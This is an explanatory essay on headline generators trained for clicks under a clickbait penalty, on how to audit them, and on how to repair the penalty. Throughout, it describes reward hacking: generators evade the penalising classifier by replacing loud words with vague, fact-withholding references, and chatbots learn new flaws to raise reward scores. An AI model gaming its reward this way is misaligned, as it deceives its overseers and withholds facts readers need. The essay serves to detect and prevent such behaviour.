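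The Apple headline with the penalty opens with "Behind Closed Doors" and turns encryption policy into "encryption secrets". Both phrases hint at hidden information, and nothing in the neutral headline does. Neither penalised headline seems more informative than its unpenalised version, and the one about Apple isn't obviously more restrained.

The five examples show that, at the published settings, a generator with a clickbait penalty can write headlines that withhold a plain fact, but they don't show how often this happens. Without the classifier's scores, we can't tell whether it gave the Lockheed headline a low clickbait score or a high one that the penalty was too weak to offset. Aperstein and colleagues also don't say how many rewrites they generated for each story. If decoding involved chance, a second attempt might have kept the $450 million figure.

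The printed examples presumably favour the method, since authors tend to choose cases that work. The facts missing from these headlines are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than they would be in a random sample. But the setup deliberately encouraged curiosity gaps, so the headlines are not evidence that a generator escaped its penalty. A generator rewarded for clicks would get a similar push toward curiosity gaps from the click data.

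Aperstein and colleagues leave human judgments, real engagement data, and separate penalties for individual tactics to future work. In their conclusion, they claim "measurable gains in engagement salience" under the penalty, but they publish no measurements to support this.

### Publishers under Facebook's penalties

Human writers have faced a similar combination of incentives. Clicks on Facebook brought news sites traffic, but Facebook sometimes changed its ranking to demote content it considered poor. Garz and Szucs (2023) describe updates in December 2013 and August 2014 that were meant to favour quality news and reduce uninformative posts. A 2016 change aimed at clickbait applied to headlines that "intentionally leave out crucial information, or mislead people", according to the announcement quoted in Quartz's *Facebook can’t kill clickbait*.

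Facebook's target thus included withheld facts, which makes it a better match for the curiosity gap than many clickbait classifiers. Quartz still doubted that the penalty would get rid of low-quality, recycled content, and argued that Facebook's own design had created the conditions for clickbait to thrive. In generator terms, Facebook had added a clickbait penalty but kept the click reward.

Facebook expected its crackdown on clickbait to make no significant difference to how widely most Pages' posts spread, according to Ragan's *What to know about Facebook’s war on clickbait*, an article for public relations staff that disputes the prediction. If Facebook was right, most publishers had little reason to change their headlines.

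There is good evidence that publishers respond to ranking changes in general. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of major American newspapers and found that the online headlines were more politically slanted and more emotional. After Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved toward that of the print headlines. But this result is about political slant, and a newspaper could make its headlines less partisan without making them more informative.

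The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a research centre at a Swedish business school, summarises a 2021 study of clickbait by Lischka and Garz. On Facebook, publishers got more clicks, likes and shares by posting more clickbait until it made up about 21% of their posts. Beyond that, more clickbait reduced engagement because it annoyed the audience. On Twitter, the threshold was 6%. Publishers didn't know these thresholds, so they kept experimenting and copied one another.

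Publishers learn by trial, error and copying, roughly as reinforcement learning does, so they could end up with clickbait that escapes a penalty even if nobody planned it. However, Lischka and Garz's thresholds describe how audiences react to clickbait, not how Facebook's penalties affected it.

The thresholds show a flaw in the click score. It rewards each headline separately, so it doesn't penalize a generator for producing so much clickbait that readers leave. In the earlier example, a click-trained generator with a filter produced 60% clickbait, nearly three times the 21% at which more clickbait started to hurt on Facebook. The two figures use different measures of clickbait, but a publisher with that much of it could plausibly gain clicks by cutting back.

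Neither Garz and Szucs nor Shen measured whether publishers responded to the penalties by using calmer words while still withholding the same facts. Garz and Szucs looked at how many posts German newspapers published about substantive political issues and how diverse these were.

The Upworthy archive could help answer this. It includes about eight months of headlines written after the August 2014 change, and Persson and colleagues note that most of Upworthy's traffic came from Facebook in those years. Researchers could sample headlines from before and after the change and have people judge separately how loud the wording is and whether the headline leaves out the main fact. The judges would need the text of the articles, which Wang and colleagues have already collected. Even the tests with faulty randomisation would be usable, because the comparison depends only on what the editors wrote.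 If loud wording declined after August 2014 and withholding didn't, that would look a lot like evasion by human writers. Upworthy may also have changed its style for other reasons, so comparing it with publishers that relied less on Facebook would make the result more convincing.

### When a mild gap is acceptable

A penalty that removed only the loud wording would still help readers if, for example, it brought the share of a generator's headlines containing "shocking" from 43.7% back to 0.7%. Using the word that often is tiresome and often misleading, because few stories are shocking.

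Calmer wording can also restore some of the facts. "You won't BELIEVE which popular spread could poison your family" leaves out the recall and the salmonella. "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella" includes them, so a reader at least knows there is a recall to look up. Some of the drop in the classifier's score would therefore reflect a real improvement.

Some people would go further and say that the remaining gap is fine. Aperstein and colleagues regard clickbait as the excessive use of devices that are normal in journalism, and they describe a legitimate version of each of their ten tactics. A legitimate curiosity gap discloses part of the story in a way that invites interest but preserves the "core factual claim". They also accept vague references, as long as the article clears them up and the headline doesn't mislead. On this view, a penalty should apply only when a headline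 withholds something essential.

This is a reasonable position for a lot of news. The headline "Tilbrook traces salmonella to one of its factories" leaves out which factory, but hardly anyone needs to know that to decide whether to read on. A publisher also needs revenue, and readers who enjoy a story may not mind that the headline made them a little curious. Mordecki and colleagues would still call many such headlines clickbait, because they define it by the omission and the motive for it, but that definition doesn't settle how much clickbait a newsroom should tolerate.

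It is hard to decide what is essential. For the recall, the "core factual claim" could be that a company has recalled a product, which "Food company recalls a popular spread" preserves. It could also be that the company has recalled its crunchy peanut butter, which the headline leaves out. Someone with a jar at home would surely choose the second reading, but a headline that preserves only the first gets a higher click score.

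A mild curiosity gap therefore does the most harm in stories where readers need the missing fact in order to act, such as recalls, scams, storm warnings and changes to benefits. Human editors usually recognize these stories and can put the fact in the headline. A classifier that reads only the headline's wording would give "Food company recalls a popular spread" and "Food company renames a popular spread" much the same score, even though only the first withholds a fact that readers need for their safety.

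## Checking a penalised generator and repairing the penalty

A lower classifier score doesn't show that the headlines now give readers the information they need, such as which spread to throw out. The developer needs to check that with measures that weren't used in training, and to compare the results for three versions of the generator: the original model, one trained for clicks without a penalty, and one trained for clicks with it. Each version should write one headline for each article in the same unseen set. The developer shouldn't select the best headlines, because selecting by click score itself adds clickbait.

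### The audit

The first check is to score every headline with both the penalising classifier and a detector trained on other data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains language models on checklists that another model grades, makes a similar comparison every 20 training steps between the grader used in training and a stronger model of a different family. If one grader is always stricter by the same amount, the gap between them stays constant, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training. It also helps to read the headlines that the penalising classifier passes and the other detector flags.

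Two detectors can still make the same mistake. If both respond mostly to wording, both scores fall when a generator switches to calm headlines that withhold facts. A panel of general language models that also read the article would be a stronger check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a requirement as met only if all three verdicts are positive. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of the headlines that omit the product and wrongly rejects 10% of those that name it. If the models' errors are independent, the panel accepts only 0.1% of the headlines that omit the product, but it rejects 27% of those that name it. The panel's figures are therefore better for comparing versions of a generator than for estimating how many headlines are really informative.

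Next, people should rate the headlines for clickbait strength, loud wording and withheld information. Each needs its own question and preferably its own raters, since someone who has just called a headline loud may judge everything else about it more harshly. Raters of withheld information also need the article, its date and the name of the publication. The headlines should be shuffled, and raters shouldn't know which version produced each one.

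A spoiler test then measures what readers learn from the headline. Before any version of the generator writes a headline, someone reads the article and writes the question that matters most, such as "Which product did Tilbrook recall?" People who have seen only the headline try to answer it. The developer should count wrong answers separately from "can't tell", because wrong answers suggest that the headline is misleading. A question-answering model can extend the test to thousands of headlines, as long as it isn't the model that computes a spoiler penalty.

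Counting the tactics in headlines before and after training shows which ones replaced the loud wording. Nofar and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict which of their ten tactics a headline uses, but its labels come from prompts to GPT-4o, so someone should check a sample by hand. Any list will miss some tactics, so it also helps to read 100 headlines from each version of the generator. A pattern that occurs in 5% of a version's headlines has a 96% chance of appearing at least twice in that sample.

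The last measurement needs real visitors and random assignment, and compares clicks with reading time or satisfaction. Reading time and satisfaction can mislead because they usually come only from people who clicked. If an informative headline tells casual readers enough that they don't click, the remaining visitors are more interested and will read for longer on average. Satisfied visits per 1,000 impressions is a better measure, but it still undervalues a good recall headline because it doesn't count a reader who throws out the jar without clicking.

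### How many headlines to rate

Suppose raters call 30% of headlines clickbait without the penalty, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 20%. The standard formula for the number of headlines from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 0.30 and 0.20,

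n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

so 300 headlines from each version are enough. With only 100, the developer would miss the fall about 62% of the time. Five ratings of one headline don't count as five headlines.

Labelling errors increase the number of headlines needed. If the raters' majority verdict is wrong for 10% of clickbait headlines and 10% of other headlines, the measured shares become 34% and 26%, and the developer needs about 510 headlines from each version. But using the same articles for all versions usually makes the comparison more precise than the formula implies.

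With three versions, 300 articles and five raters, each question needs 4,500 ratings. At 30 seconds each, that is 37.5 hours. If judging withheld information takes two minutes because raters have to read the article, that question alone takes 150 hours. A live test needs less labour but a lot of traffic. Distinguishing a click rate of 1.4% from one of 1.6% takes about 58,000 impressions for each version.

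### Reading a set of results

The results below are invented, with 300 headlines from each version and enough traffic to measure clicks reliably.

| Measure | Original model | Click-trained, no penalty | Click-trained, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising classifier, average score | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Detector trained on other data, average score | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Clickbait strength, human raters | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
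| Headlines that raters call loud | 8% | 61% | 12% |
| Headlines that raters say withhold the main fact | 24% | 66% | 68% |
| Readers who can answer the prepared question | 70% | 27% | 25% |
| Headlines with a vague reference such as "a popular spread" | 10% | 31% | 54% |
| Click rate | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Visitors who say the article was worth the click | 70% | 40% | 42% |

The penalised generator seems less clickbaiting than the original model, according to the classifier, and gets 40% more clicks. A team that saw only these two measures would be pleased with the result.

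The penalty lowered the classifier's score by 0.54 but the human raters' average by only 0.18. The two were close before the penalty (0.72 and 0.70), so their scales are comparable, and about two thirds of the drop in the classifier's score comes from the generator evading the classifier. The remaining third is a real reduction in clickbait and comes from calmer wording, as loud headlines fell from 61% to 12%.

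The generator is no better about withholding information, since the changes from 66% to 68% and from 27% to 25% could easily be chance in a sample of 300 headlines. The rise in vague references is far too large to be chance, and the generator now writes them instead of "SHOCKING". Nobody filtered the headlines, so the change must come from the generator.

The models should be compared by click rate multiplied by satisfaction. The original model gets 7.0 satisfied visits per 1,000 impressions, the unpenalised generator 6.4 and the penalised one 5.9. The publisher would be better off with the original model, even without counting the harm to readers who still have the wrong jar.

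Other patterns would point to other problems:

| Audit result | Repair to try |
|---|---|
| The classifier's score falls but the raters' doesn't | Retrain the classifier on the generator's headlines |
| Raters confirm the fall, but readers still can't answer the question | Add a penalty for withheld information |
| One tactic falls and another rises | Penalise tactics separately, or add penalties during training |
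| The generator overuses words from popular topics | Correct the click signal |
| Clicks rise and satisfied visits don't | Change what the click score rewards |

### Retraining the classifier on the generator's headlines

The classifier learned from headlines that people wrote before the generator existed. The obvious repair is for the developer to have people rate the penalised generator's headlines, then add the rated headlines to the training data and retrain the classifier. The developer then trains the generator again under the new penalty and repeats the cycle if necessary.

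Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such cycles on a small chatbot model. They trained a reward model (a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer), trained the chatbot to maximise its score, and collected new comparisons of the chatbot's responses. They ran four rounds, each with comparisons for 1,000 instructions. A much larger preference model stood in for the human raters and measured the true quality of the responses.

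The reward model became harder to exploit with each round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was the most reliable way to train it. Chatbots that continued from the previous round often kept the bad behaviour they had learned, even under a better reward model.

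Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, got a less encouraging result with a counselling chatbot. The chatbot had learned several known flaws because its reward model favoured them. They retrained the reward model after adding about 15,000 pairs of responses to the original 30,000. Each new pair contained one response without these flaws and one with at least one of them. The chatbot's score from the retrained reward model still rose steadily, while the quality of its counselling first improved and then declined. It had mostly learned different flaws that raised its score.

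This was a single round, so more rounds might bring further gains. The new pairs may also have preserved some of the old reward model's biases, because every preferred response had to score in the old model's top quarter. A developer should avoid this by asking people to rate the headlines without looking at the old classifier's scores. The counselling reward model's test accuracy barely moved, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so test accuracy isn't a good way to judge the repair.

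Retraining the classifier takes little time or compute, but labelling headlines and training new generators take much more. Three rounds, each with five raters labelling 1,000 headlines, require 15,000 ratings, or 125 hours at 30 seconds each, plus three full training runs for the generator. Some of the headlines should have high click scores and low clickbait scores, because that is where the serious mistakes are, and the rest should be chosen at random.

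Retraining the classifier on new human ratings is worth doing when raters agree that the generator's headlines are clickbait but the classifier gives them low scores. If the raters disagree about calm headlines that withhold a fact, more ratings of the same kind will reproduce the disagreement, so the rating instructions need to change first. The repair has worked if the classifier and the raters also agree on headlines from the newly trained generator, because agreement on the old headlines shows only that the classifier has learned its training data.

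### Separate penalties for tactics

A single clickbait score lets a generator make up for more withholding with less shouting. Separate scores prevent this:

total = click score − λ₁ × loud wording − λ₂ × withheld information

The second score can come from the spoiler-based penalty or from a classifier that reads the article. The developer can then set λ₂ high enough to make headlines name the product, and keep λ₁ low to allow lively headlines.

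There is little direct evidence for this repair. Aperstein and colleagues suggest that building their tactic controls into reinforcement learning may make the controls more robust when tactics are combined, but they haven't tried it. Tactics can also overlap. The headline "You won't BELIEVE which popular spread could poison your family" could count as a curiosity gap, an ambiguous reference and an unfinished narrative, and would then be penalised three times for one omission. Nofar and colleagues also leave separating overlapping tactics to future work.

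Tuning with five values of λ per penalty means testing 25 combinations for two penalties and almost ten million for ten, so two or three penalties are a sensible limit. The repair is worth making when the audit shows one tactic replacing another, as in the invented results. It can be judged successful only if loud wording and withheld information both fall and more readers answer the prepared question correctly. If only the count of vague references falls, the generator may have switched to another tactic.

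### Penalties that change during training

A fixed list of penalties covers only the tactics that the developer expected. Baldo and colleagues update the list while the model trains. Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores, looks for flaws in those that scored above average, and proposes penalties for them. Each proposal needs evidence from at least two prompts, and each update adds at most one penalty. Another pass discards proposals that overlap with the existing list.

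A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed flaws in the response

A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it, and can return if the behaviour reappears. Updates run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait.

They tested this on counselling and creative writing, training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task. The quality scores come from separate benchmarks and range from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing. "End" is the average over the versions saved between steps 150 and 200.

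| | Counselling, best version | Counselling, end | Writing, best version | Writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model's own scores, by contrast, were higher at the end of training without the penalties, at 1.00 against 0.92 for counselling and 12.19 against 10.93 for writing. A developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the worse model both times. Because GLM 5.2 had supplied the penalties and also rated the counselling benchmark, its ratings could have favoured the penalised model, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. The penalised model's lead was at least as large in both sets of ratings.

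Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost nothing to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". With changing penalties, "Okay" spread in the same way until the list included a penalty for it, because the method can only react to flaws that have already appeared.

These results don't show that the changes themselves matter. Baldo and colleagues compare their method with training on the reward model alone, so a fixed list of the same penalties might have done as well. The list grew to cover 20 flaws in counselling and 15 in writing, but only one penalty, for overlong stories, ever returned. It joined the list at step 25 and again at step 45, with a higher word limit in its description.

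Stopping training earlier would also have raised scores a lot. For counselling, the best version without penalties scored 0.30 above the average at the end of training, which is two thirds of the 0.45 gained with penalties. For writing, the proportion was 60%. However, a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, and choosing the best version on the same benchmark slightly overstates its quality. Anyone who already runs the audit on several saved versions of a headline generator should still try stopping earlier before building anything more complicated.

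For headlines, the model that proposes penalties would need to see the articles to write a penalty such as "calls the product 'a popular spread' although the article names it". Even then it might not propose one, because the published instructions call for being conservative and reporting only flaws that clearly make a response worse. A developer should therefore list withheld information as a flaw in the instructions, or put that penalty on the initial list.

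The main drawback is the compute needed for checking. With 512 responses per step, 200 steps require about 100,000 checks. At 610 words per article, the checking model would process more than 60 million words per training run. This much checking makes sense when audits keep finding new tactics and retraining after each one would take more compute. A drop in the listed flaws can't show that the method worked, because the generator was trained against that list. If it did work, blind raters should find less clickbait, and someone reading a fresh sample should find no new dominant pattern.

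### Correcting the click signal

The fault may lie in the click score rather than the penalty. Historical logs record how often people clicked on each headline, but those rates also depend on the topic, the hour and the number of visitors that day. Suppose a vague headline about a celebrity has a click rate of 3.0% and a plain one about the local council has a rate of 1.0%. If celebrity stories get 1.7 percentage points more under any headline, vagueness accounts for at most 0.3 points of the 2-point difference. A generator trained on the raw rates would learn to write vague headlines for council stories.

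*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how easily a model can learn a feature that coincides with high scores without causing them. On a question-and-answer forum, answers posted on Mondays got higher scores, probably because more people were visiting. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to those answers and trained a language model on the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 13.7% of the model's answers contained "Happy", close to the one in seven in the training data. After preference optimisation on the scores, 21.2% did, although the greeting doesn't make an answer better.

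His remedy estimates the effect of a known outside factor and subtracts it before training:

corrected score = observed score − estimated effect of the outside factor

He estimates that effect with an instrumental variable, which shifts the outside factor but affects the outcome only through it. Since nobody knows the true effects in real logs, he tested the method on sports headlines with invented outcomes. The outcome rose with how positive the headline was and how popular the team was.

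When popularity was unrelated to positivity, training on the raw outcomes raised the average positivity of the generated headlines from 0.48 to 0.73, while training with the correction raised it to 0.84. The generator trained on the raw outcomes also mentioned popular East Coast teams 1,190 times in 3,000 headlines, compared with 531 times for the generator trained with the correction.

In a harder test, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of positivity, and each unit of popularity added 0.1 to the outcome. Positivity's direct effect was 1, but its total effect was 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so its benefit did not show in the raw outcomes. Training on the raw outcomes left positivity at 0.49, and giving the model popularity as an extra input hardly helped. With the correction, positivity reached 0.85.

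The method corrects only for factors that the publisher has recorded, and real clicks won't follow such a simple formula. It also can't remove a real preference, so if withholding the product's name does make people click, the corrected score still rewards withholding it and the generator still needs a penalty.

Comparing headlines within a properly randomised test already removes differences between topics, so the correction adds little there. Loghmani measured the value of randomised tests by training click predictors on Upworthy's headlines. A predictor trained on tested pairs had an AUROC of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. A second predictor, trained on a single headline from each test, as in historical logs, had an AUROC of 0.74. Some of that gap may exist because the second predictor had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from.

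The correction takes little computing time. In the simulation, training a reward model took three to five minutes and the reinforcement learning took two to three hours. It is harder to record the right factors and find a believable way to estimate their effects. The effort is worthwhile for a newsroom with years of logs and few tests. The newsroom should set aside a small set of randomised tests, because the clearest sign of success is that the corrected predictor picks more of the winning headlines. If the correction works, the audit should also show words tied to popular topics becoming less common in headlines about other subjects.

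### Keeping the click model for ranking

The most cautious repair is to stop training the generator on clicks. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *PushGen*, which writes phone notifications for the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They explored preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but warn that both can amplify biases in the click reward. Readers click more when a notification mentions an idol's name or a specific number, so a generator could learn to add these whether or not they match the video.

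This bias works against vagueness, which mostly raised clicks in Upworthy's tests, so a developer shouldn't assume that training for clicks from any audience will teach a generator to withhold information. The bias also makes a faithfulness check more important, because a made-up name would both raise the click model's score and lower a penalty for withheld information.

Their generator instead learns to imitate successful past notifications in chosen styles, such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. It writes several candidates, and a BERT model trained on small live tests picks the one most likely to be clicked. Given a pair, this model picked the winner 73.6% of the time. A larger version was slightly more accurate on past data but did worse with live users, which is another reason not to rely on offline accuracy.

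In live tests, the new system replaced 85.2% of machine-written notifications, and the click rate on machine-written notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for the public pool of videos, including those that people wrote, the click rate rose by 4.026%. Click rates can evidently rise a lot without training the generator on a click reward.

The share of videos for which the click model picked a suspense notification rose from 6% to 11.8% after the generator's training. Most of the rise came from the generator beating the old notifications more often, for 83% of videos instead of 44%, rather than from a drift toward clickbait. Among the generated notifications that won, the share using suspense rose from 13.6% to 14.2%.

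Bie and colleagues leave the effect on readers largely untested. They report no clickbait ratings, viewing times after a click or satisfaction scores for the new notifications. They had some of this information for past notifications, which they kept for training only if fewer than 40% of the resulting views were short, more than 50% were long and under 1% of users reacted with dislike. This filter should keep out the worst clickbait, but the final choice among candidates depends on predicted clicks alone. They also publish no results for a generator trained with the click reward, so we can't tell how many clicks they gave up by being cautious.

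Ranking requires generating several candidates per article and gives up any extra clicks that training would have brought. It suits publishers for whom an invented fact is worse than a lost click, and those without the resources to repeatedly audit a changing generator. The audit should cover the headlines that the ranking selects, since those are the ones readers see. If they produce more satisfied visits than the old headlines, and readers can answer the prepared question at least as often, the publisher has gained clicks without withholding more facts.
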